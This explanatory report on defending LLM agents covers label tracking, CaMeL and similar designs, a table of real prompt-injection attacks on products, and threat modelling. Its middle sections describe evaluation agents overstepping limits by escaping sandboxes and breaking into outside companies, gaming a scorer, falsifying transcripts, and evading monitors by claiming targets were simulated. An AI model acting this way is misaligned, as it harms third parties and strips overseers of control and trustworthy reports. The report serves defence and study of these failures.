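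**Labelling.** An *integrity* label records whether data came from a trusted source. A *confidentiality* label can list the people who may read the data. Ordinary code assigns both labels when data enters the system.

**Propagation.** When the agent combines several inputs, the result takes on all their restrictions. It is untrusted if any input is untrusted. Its reader list is the intersection of the inputs' reader lists, R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, so it includes only people who appear on every list.

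Suppose the email assistant has read the employee's request, a stranger's email and the draft settlement.

| Text | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Stranger's email | No | The employee and the stranger |
| Draft settlement | Yes | The legal department, including the employee |
| Assistant's next output | No | The employee |

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the policy. A mail policy might allow an email only if every recipient is a permitted reader and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. If the assistant tries to send the settlement to the stranger, the call fails both tests, however persuasive the stranger's email was.

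**Exceptions.** Some useful tasks require moving information in ways these rules forbid. *Declassification* permits a specific release of confidential data, as when the head of the legal department allows an outside law firm to read the draft. *Endorsement* treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, as when the employee confirms that an address in an email is correct. If whoever grants the exception is wrong, the system will still release the data or trust it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists finding principled ways to relax labels safely as an open problem.

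### Why labels spread until they block everything

When ordinary code adds a price and a tax, a tracker can establish that the total doesn't depend on the customer's address. A tracker can't rule out inputs this way for a language model, which computes each token from a weighted mixture of the whole context. Even the single word "yes" might reveal a secret, if the model produced it because a confidential settlement exceeded a million euros. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label attached to any of its inputs.

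The restrictions then accumulate, a problem called *label explosion*. Each output joins the context and affects the next one, so an ordinary agent can never lose a label it has picked up. After the assistant reads twelve messages from different senders, its context is untrusted and the employee may be the only permitted reader left. The assistant can no longer send anyone even a brief "thank you".

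Researchers are looking for finer labels. One idea is to estimate how much information from each input reaches the output, and another is to remove an input and see whether the agent's action changes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tracks influence through rewording, decisions and stored memories. In 400 test scenarios, its tool detected flows from source to action substantially better than a baseline modelled on FIDES. The tool works offline, so it can help an auditor find a leak but can't stop the message that causes it.

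The more practical solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL on one email task

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a program and a label-checking interpreter. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a small email task. A version for the legal mail would start with the request "Get our lawyer's address from my latest email and send her the draft settlement." The privileged model might write this program:

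```
mail = latest_email()
lawyer = ask_quarantined("What is the lawyer's address?", mail, type=Address)
draft = open_file("draft settlement")
send(to=lawyer, attachment=draft)
```

The system then handles the task as follows.

1. **The privileged model plans from the request alone.** It sees the employee's words and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail, so no email can add a line to the program.
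2. **The interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is ordinary code. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. **The quarantined model reads the email.** It must return an email address. If the message also asks for every contract in the company's files, nothing happens, because the program contains no such search and the quarantined model can't call tools.
4. **The interpreter carries the labels forward.** It knows that `lawyer` came from `mail`, so the address is untrusted too. The planner's own context stays clean, since the address never enters it.
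5. **The interpreter checks the send call.** If the policy recognises the address as a known contact, the message goes out. If not, the system can ask the employee to approve it.

The last two steps fix a flaw in the original dual LLM pattern. A stranger could write "the lawyer's new address is…" and the quarantined model might return the stranger's address. Without labels, the program would then send the draft there. Labels don't keep the false address from reaching the send call, but they allow the policy to block the call or give the employee a chance to block it.

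CaMeL has more trouble when the email determines which actions are needed. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would complete it whatever the data contained. In symbols, if S(d) is the set of sequences that work for data d, the task is data independent when

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

The lawyer task is mildly data dependent, because one argument comes from the email. A request to complete everything on today's to-do list is much harder to plan, because the tools it requires can't be determined until something reads the list.

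### What CaMeL costs

Independent tests find that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo but greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 of them, but a small share of attacks succeeded against it.

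In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They ran 16 tasks three times each. The attack columns count completed runs under attack, combined across models.

| System | Models | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 2 | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 runs |
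| CaMeL, policy checks on | 2 | 37.5% for both | 0 of 588 runs |
| Randori, policy checks on | 3 | 65% to 75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

Most of CaMeL's protection in this test came from planning before reading untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. With the policy checks off, fewer than 1% of attack runs succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half.

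The policy checks may be more useful than they appear on AgentDojo, which is older than CaMeL and whose standard attacks mostly try to redirect the agent. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would target the values passing through the plan, which only the policy checks protect. The sample is also small, so the 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

Two of the five successful attacks exploited the plan itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a small program that could run whichever tool the file named. This gave control to whoever wrote the file, even though the planner had received nothing malicious.

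Other measurements vary with the model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), agents using CaMeL or another defence, DRIFT, completed 26% to 67% of tasks across five models, with attack success rates of at most 6.4%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL also takes longer to run, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

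### Can the tracking itself be trusted?

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. In one, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false only if the customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter never labels `rich` as secret. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

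CaMeL can also leak secrets through retries. When it blocks a program, code outside the label-tracking interpreter may try again. Whether the program gets blocked can depend on a secret, so a retry can reveal one yes-or-no fact about that secret. An attacker who can cause enough retries can recover the whole secret one fact at a time.

These are flaws in one implementation, and a better interpreter can remove them. Garby and colleagues built one and proved a form of *noninterference* for it, with every proof checked by computer. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, then the results labelled as trusted must have the same probabilities in both, apart from differences in how often the runs fail to finish. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the distance between the two distributions is at most

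(d₁ + d₂) / 2

If the failure rates are 2% and 4%, an attacker can shift the probability of any trusted result by at most 3 percentage points.

Randori runs on this interpreter. To avoid retries on real data, it first tests its program in an artificial copy of the account. The planner may include endorsements in the program, which are exceptions to the guarantee, but it must choose them before reading anything from outside. An endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted influence, but the proof shows that it leaves the protection of secrets intact. Without endorsements, two of the models completed 54% and 62.5% of tasks instead of 65% and 75%, and no attack succeeded.

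### Simpler designs

Many agents don't need a custom interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what useful work a more restricted agent can do. They offer six patterns based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

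| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do, or what the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't adapt to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside data | An entry in the user's calendar can change the text of an email about today's schedule |
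| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers only as named variables | The answers may be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | False data can still pass through the program |
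| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has chosen an action | The model can't use details from the original prompt in its reply |

The last pattern addresses hostile users. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's message, and then writes the reply from the search results.

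FIDES offers more flexibility. It chooses actions one at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but stores a tool result in a variable if reading it would add restrictions to the planner's context. When it needs information from the variable, a quarantined model extracts an answer in a fixed format. With policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o. With policies off, its added mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) extends this approach to have the agent consider labels as it plans, so it needs to ask for approval less often.

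A gate on individual tool calls can reduce usefulness less than CaMeL does. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into such gates. In its tests on AgentDojo tasks, no attack succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points. A simpler defence, in which a model selects the tools for each task in advance, lowered completion by 20.8 points and still let 11.8% of attacks through. But *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for the same kind of tool selection with GPT-4o and found no loss of usefulness, with a 6.5% attack success rate. The effect of a restriction on usefulness evidently depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

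Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are a harder case, because they normally check the screen before every action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner write a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on 109 tasks when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed 28% of the tasks. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner at every step.

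### Would these rules have stopped real attacks?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven demonstrated attacks on AI products and identifies which established security principles each one violated. The principles include least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, protection of the trusted base from tampering, and designs that allow for human error. The table follows the paper's summary.

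| Target | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | An email got Copilot to hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent (open ports) | A web page got it to publish its file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin (secrets) | Injected text got it to send out secret keys | Least privilege, information flow |
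| Claude Code | A code file got it to leak keys with `ping` | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor, a code editor | A malicious support ticket got it to leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix, an attack on computer-use agents | A web page got the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human error |
| ChatGPT's memory | A web page planted an instruction that leaked later conversations | Tampering, information flow |
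| Amp, a coding agent | Injected text got it to change its own security settings | Tampering, information flow |
| DeepSeek | A file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools (Terminal DiLLMa) | Model output contained control codes that the terminal executed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | A GitHub issue led it to copy personal data to an attacker's page | Information flow, human error |

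Many of these failures have familiar remedies. Amp should not have been able to edit its own settings, just as an ordinary program should not be able to rewrite the operating system's permissions. The remedy for the terminal attack was to filter control codes. These cases support the view that companies could prevent much harm without first solving prompt injection.

The analysis is weaker evidence that a complete set of principles would work. Its authors chose the attacks and classified them afterwards, but did not build the defences and rerun the attacks against them. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. The sample contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how often existing controls prevented attacks. Information flow appears in every row, partly because the category covers almost any outside influence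 or theft of data.

Some classifications are also debatable. The paper's summary table omits a violation of least privilege that the discussion includes for ChatGPT's memory, and two principles that the discussion includes for Cursor. For Operator, the table includes human error but the discussion does not. For several attacks, the paper's suggested defence depends on solving problems it describes as open, such as how to write a precise policy for each task.

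### False data and permitted harm

Even perfect enforcement leaves some attacks possible. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had authorised a payment based on the file, so the agent made the attacker's payment. Blocking all payments based on the file would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from completing the user's task.

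CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their own evaluation and excluded it from their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of information-flow defences, because provenance can show that a number came from a file but not that it is right. A system can verify the number only by checking another source, such as the signed approvals described earlier.

Conventional operating-system controls detect even less. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, note that an injection inside a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or network connections. An agent that writes a file based on a poisoned memory looks normal at that level too. They propose a mandatory layer between agents and the operating system that would also track meaning and origin.

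False data can also determine which branch of a safe plan an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. They tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check the first, but their attacks got past both. The attacker still can't add a new action, such as emailing a password, but a click can do different things depending on where it lands.

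Harm can also occur without deception when the agent acts. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that an agent with permission to send email can send a harmful email. Rules can reduce such harm by limiting recipients, amounts and frequency. Limits on payments, like the refund caps described earlier, give the company a known maximum loss, which it may prefer to an unknown probability of a larger one.

### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

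The low completion rates are a serious objection, especially for assistants that people expect to handle varied requests. But some of the uncompleted tasks were unsafe. Garby and colleagues cite another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that many of the tasks involved information flows that no secure policy would allow. A benchmark counts refusing such a task as a failure, even if a company would want the refusal.

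CaMeL's value also depends on what a company would do without it. If the company would otherwise give the agent full access, using CaMeL means losing more than half of the agent's usefulness in some tests. But a company that would otherwise refuse to connect an agent to its bank account gains from one that completes a third of the tasks safely. Zou and colleagues argue that strong enforcement makes agents more capable, because operators can give them more powerful tools. That is plausible, but it depends on the enforcement withstanding the agent as well as outsiders, which it failed to do in some incidents in 2026.

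Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that explicit restrictions are better than ones the model has to infer. This is a good argument for writing down firm limits, but it doesn't show that explicit rules can cover everything the model would otherwise have to judge.

### Google's hybrid position

Google's published approach combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that neither is enough alone.

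The first layer is a *policy engine* outside the model that can allow an action, block it or ask the user. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and require confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. It can also take recent events into account, such as by blocking emails to outsiders just after the agent has read data from a suspicious source.

Rules enforced outside the model are predictable and testable, but they can't always tell a good action from a bad one. Sending an email after reading a document may be exactly what the user requested, or it may be data theft. A rule that can't distinguish the two must either allow the theft or block the user's request. Writing enough rules to distinguish every case is hard when an agent has many tools.

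The second layer therefore uses models. Google trains its main model on examples of attacks, uses smaller models to look for suspicious inputs and outputs, and may have a model predict whether a plan will end badly. These defences can respond to situations that no rule covers. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can fool the models, and so don't consider these defences sufficient for critical or irreversible actions.

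*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a stricter position on the model but supports using models for planning and interpretation, as long as something independent authorises protected actions. The practical difference depends on what the second layer may do. If it can only refuse actions that the rules would allow, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what the rules permit. If it can grant exceptions, such as endorsing an unknown address, the guarantee for those cases is only as good as the model's judgement. In the email assistant, a model could safely be allowed to hold back a suspicious message to the law firm, but not to add a recipient.

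## What if the harmful decision starts with the agent itself?

A security model has to cover harm that no outsider started. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, with no attacker directing them. Rules enforced outside the model can stop such actions just as they stop those caused by injected instructions, but designers have to expect an agent to look for ways round the rules.

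### Four routes to the same email

If the email assistant tried to send the draft settlement to the other side without permission, the send function would receive the same arguments whichever of these four causes led to the attempt.

| Cause | How it leads to the email | Likely response if a rule blocks the email |
|---|---|---|
| Outside manipulation | A stranger's message asks for the file | Whatever the stranger's text asks for next |
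| Honest error | Two contacts share a surname, and the assistant picks the wrong one | It corrects the address or reports the failure |
| Overreach | The employee wants the case closed today, and the assistant decides that sending the draft will help | It looks for another way to close the case |
| Different goals | Training has left the model aiming for something else, such as a high score from software that counts closed cases | It looks for another way, and perhaps hides it |

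A rule that forbids the email blocks it whatever the cause. The cause still matters afterwards, because an agent that made a mistake has no reason to work around the refusal.

Overreach and different goals can be hard to tell apart. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes learns an unintended way to earn the reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model that cheats in this way may be pursuing its task too hard, or it may have learned to pursue the score even if the task doesn't get done.

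Not everybody would call all four causes a security problem. On a narrow view, security fixes what the agent may do, and a poor decision within those limits is a reliability matter for whoever trains and tests the model. AgentKernel, the operating layer that Zou and colleagues propose, suits this division. It computes an agent's effective permissions as the overlap of three sets:

S(effective) = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

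The developer sets the agent's maximum permissions, the operator grants some of them, and the current context can narrow them further. If all three sets of permissions allow an email, the agent is permitted to send it even if it is badly judged.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". It neither assumes nor rules out that the model has hidden goals. This wider approach still allows harm that the policy permits, so the two designs are more alike than they first appear. They differ in what their designers must expect, because people who look for reliability faults can usually assume that the faults will not adapt to their checks, and that assumption is unsafe with an agent that keeps trying.

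In the same paper, a prohibited action does not count as a violation if the monitor blocks it in time. That is a fair way to judge the monitor, but the attempt is still evidence about the agent, and a company that ignores it may miss a warning.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated environments with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used an internal software-package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

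Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI shared the agents' transcripts with three outside researchers: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Most hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scorer worked.

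The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried.

Most of this looks like overreach, but some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that they could run experiments for the others, which their assigned task cannot explain. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing, and that both had become more common during training runs that led to the main model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents.

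*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

- **Complete mediation.** The package service made outside requests on the agents' behalf without an adequate check.
- **Secure information flow.** Its shared storage let supposedly isolated agents communicate.
- **Least privilege.** Access meant for fetching packages gave the agents much wider network access.

Many runs also shared one credential, which makes it hard to identify the source of a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's version of complete mediation requires that identification. Detection partly worked. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

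### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In each test, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
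|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
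| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Least privilege failed because the agents had a connection they were not supposed to have, and complete mediation failed because nothing checked where their traffic was going. The instructions also did not list which systems were in scope, so the models had no explicit limit to follow.

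In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It withdrew that diagnosis in September. It still regarded the configuration error as the immediate cause, but had also found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

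The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic then restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from using the original route.

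Reminders of the task's scope also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. So an agent's own recent activity can weaken a rule's effect, even without compaction or a long document in between.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right this time, so it is unclear how they would behave on a real network.

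### Will outside enforcement hold?

The incidents intensified a dispute about the approach in the previous section. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a September 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green for the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it.

The July timeline supports this view. OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 9 July, an agent had used a separate, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. The defenders had to close every route because the agents needed only one, and any agent could pass what it found to hundreds of others. OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully robust, and that models may attack the controls themselves. Its systems also change constantly, so an update that looks harmless can open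 a gap.

On the other side, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the failures show incomplete enforcement, not that enforcement cannot work. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to verify, but the package service was a large, general-purpose program. Anthropic's models met no barrier and used basic techniques. Crossing a badly configured boundary doesn't require a modern model either. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* describes a 2019 prototype from the security company Horizon3.ai that got beyond its developer's home network because of a misconfigured firewall.

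The second side explains the 2026 incidents better. But an analyst can name a failed principle after any breach, so the explanation does not show that anyone can build a complete boundary around a useful system. None of these incidents tested a small, purpose-built monitor of the kind Anderson described.

OpenAI's response is to use several independent controls for each purpose. As an illustration, suppose an agent has a probability *p* of getting past each of three controls, and a probability *c* of finding one flaw that disables them all, such as a stolen administrator password. If the controls are otherwise independent, the chance that all three fail is

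c + (1 − c)p³

With *p* at 10% and no common flaw, the chance that all three controls fail is 0.1%. If *c* is 2%, it is about 2.1%, and a fourth control would hardly reduce it. Controls that share a password, a supplier or an administrator therefore add less protection than the same number of independent controls. A company should also consider what an agent could reach if every control failed, and keep its most sensitive systems out of that reach.

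### Is an agent like an insider?

An insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai and Evan Peña of Armadin, both security companies, told Axios that companies should treat agents as insider threats by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do on the network. Some of the usual controls on insiders work better on agents than others do.

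**Separation of duties** means that no one person can, for example, both request and approve a payment. It works for agents if the approver is separate from the agent making the request. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the OpenAI message board during the main attack took part in it. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset and dropped the idea when another agent refused. But that check depended on the agents' own judgement, and both had been taking part in the wider effort. A person or ordinary code is a safer approver than a second agent that the first can message.

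**Logging** also carries over, provided the agent cannot alter the log. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors use a different record. Zou and colleagues propose that a component outside the agent sign each record with a key the agent never holds.

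Deterrence does not transfer well to AI agents. The agents expected a scorer to catch them cheating, and at least 20% responded by showing clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The threat of failure did not reliably deter them either, since some agents accepted failure to help the others.

**Vetting** has a mixed record. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

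Developers can put the same model back in the same situation many times, which employers cannot do with an employee. The internal research model seemed to behave well because it stopped the attack on its own. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases.

**One identity per person** is the hardest control to copy for AI agents. A company gives each employee an account so that its logs show who did what, and it closes the account when the employee leaves. OpenAI's agents shared a credential and could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Agents also passed on their work near the end of their runs. The one that started the message board gave its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget.

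Zou and colleagues propose giving each agent a credential that records its developer, code, operator and place of deployment. An agent could pass only part of its permissions to a sub-agent, and cancelling an agent's credential would also cancel those of all its sub-agents. This would make official delegation traceable, but it would not take back a password or notes that one agent had already shared with another.

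### Can written reasoning serve as an audit record?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators relied on this text to learn what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI found that its models' written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says its current monitoring of this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

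The same text can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested two safeguards on records of its first three incidents: a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, including the written reasoning, and the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, which does not see the agent's explanations.

| Model | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Automatic-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
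| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. With the internal research model, however, the reasoning exposed the harm, because the actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise.

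Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the model's improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

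A model's answers may also depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during reruns whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the answer would stay private.

An agent's written reasoning is therefore useful for showing that an action is harmful, but only weak evidence that it is acceptable. If an agent writes that it is leaving the scope of its task, someone should stop it. If it writes that the target is simulated or that the user would approve, the monitor should check the claim against other evidence. One option is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. Based on Anthropic's figures, this would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.

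### What to record about each decision

After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what an investigation of such an incident should establish. According to The Decoder, its questions include which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can answer these questions only if the system kept the right records, so the email assistant's designers should specify at least the records needed to answer them.

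| Record | Example | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Model version, run, and the employee or agent that started it | Many runs may share a model and an account |
| What limits applied | The request, the permissions in force and the systems in scope | Without a stated scope, overreach is hard to establish |
| What the model had read | The full context, including any summary that replaced earlier text | Mythos 5's answers about real-world harm changed after compaction |
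| What it proposed and what happened | The requested email, and separately the mail server's record of what it sent | The agent's own transcript may be false |
| What it did after a refusal | Each further attempt to send the file | Repeated attempts suggest more than a simple mistake |
| Its written reasoning | The text, marked as unverified, and whether training penalised its contents | The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading |

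These records will contain confidential mail, so the company also has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

Designers should also decide who can stop the agent and what happens if nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, and it is working on automatic shutdown if nobody answers. The agent also needs a way to stop. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they saw no way to report what they had found, and the early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. An email assistant should be able to report that it cannot finish a job within its permissions, and the company should not score that report as a failure.

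Tests should include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its limits. The employee might ask for a signed settlement by noon when the only person who can sign it is on a flight. Testers should count how often the assistant oversteps its limits and how often it gives up on similar tasks that it could have finished within them. They should also run the test long after the last reminder of the rules, because Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder it had just read.

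## What should a threat model for such a system contain?

A threat model for an agent needs a diagram and lists of assets and attackers, as one for ordinary software does. For each important failure, it should also state which rule ordinary code enforces and what the company leaves to the model's judgement. Several bodies have published lists of threats to agents that help designers notice dangers, but the categories in these lists overlap, and official guidance on controls for agents is still incomplete.

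### How engineers model threats to ordinary software

Engineers usually start with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the software, the processes that handle the data, the places that store it and the flows between them. For a web shop, the diagram might include the customer's browser, the shop's server, the order database and the payment provider. The engineers then mark the trust boundaries. One runs between the browser and the server, because the customer controls everything on the browser's side.

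Next they ask what could go wrong at each element and flow in the diagram. STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999, lists six kinds of threat. It also works for much of the email assistant.

| Category | Web shop | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **S**poofing: pretending to be someone else | A thief logs in with a customer's password | A stranger forges a quotation from the employee |
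| **T**ampering: changing data or code without permission | A customer alters the price in an order | An email plants a false note in the assistant's memory |
| **R**epudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies placing an order | The log shows a message from the employee's account, but not whether the employee or the assistant sent it |
| **I**nformation disclosure | A faulty page shows another customer's address | The assistant sends the draft settlement to a stranger |
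| **D**enial of service | A flood of requests takes the shop offline | An email sets off an endless series of file searches |
| **E**levation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | A customer opens the administrator's page | A stranger gets the assistant to search files that only the employee may search |

For each threat, the team decides whether to remove the feature, add a control or accept the risk. It then tests the controls it has added.

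### Which steps work for an agent

The diagram, the list of assets and most of the boundaries carry over. The mail server, file store, memory store, runtime and send function are ordinary software, and engineers can apply STRIDE to them as usual.

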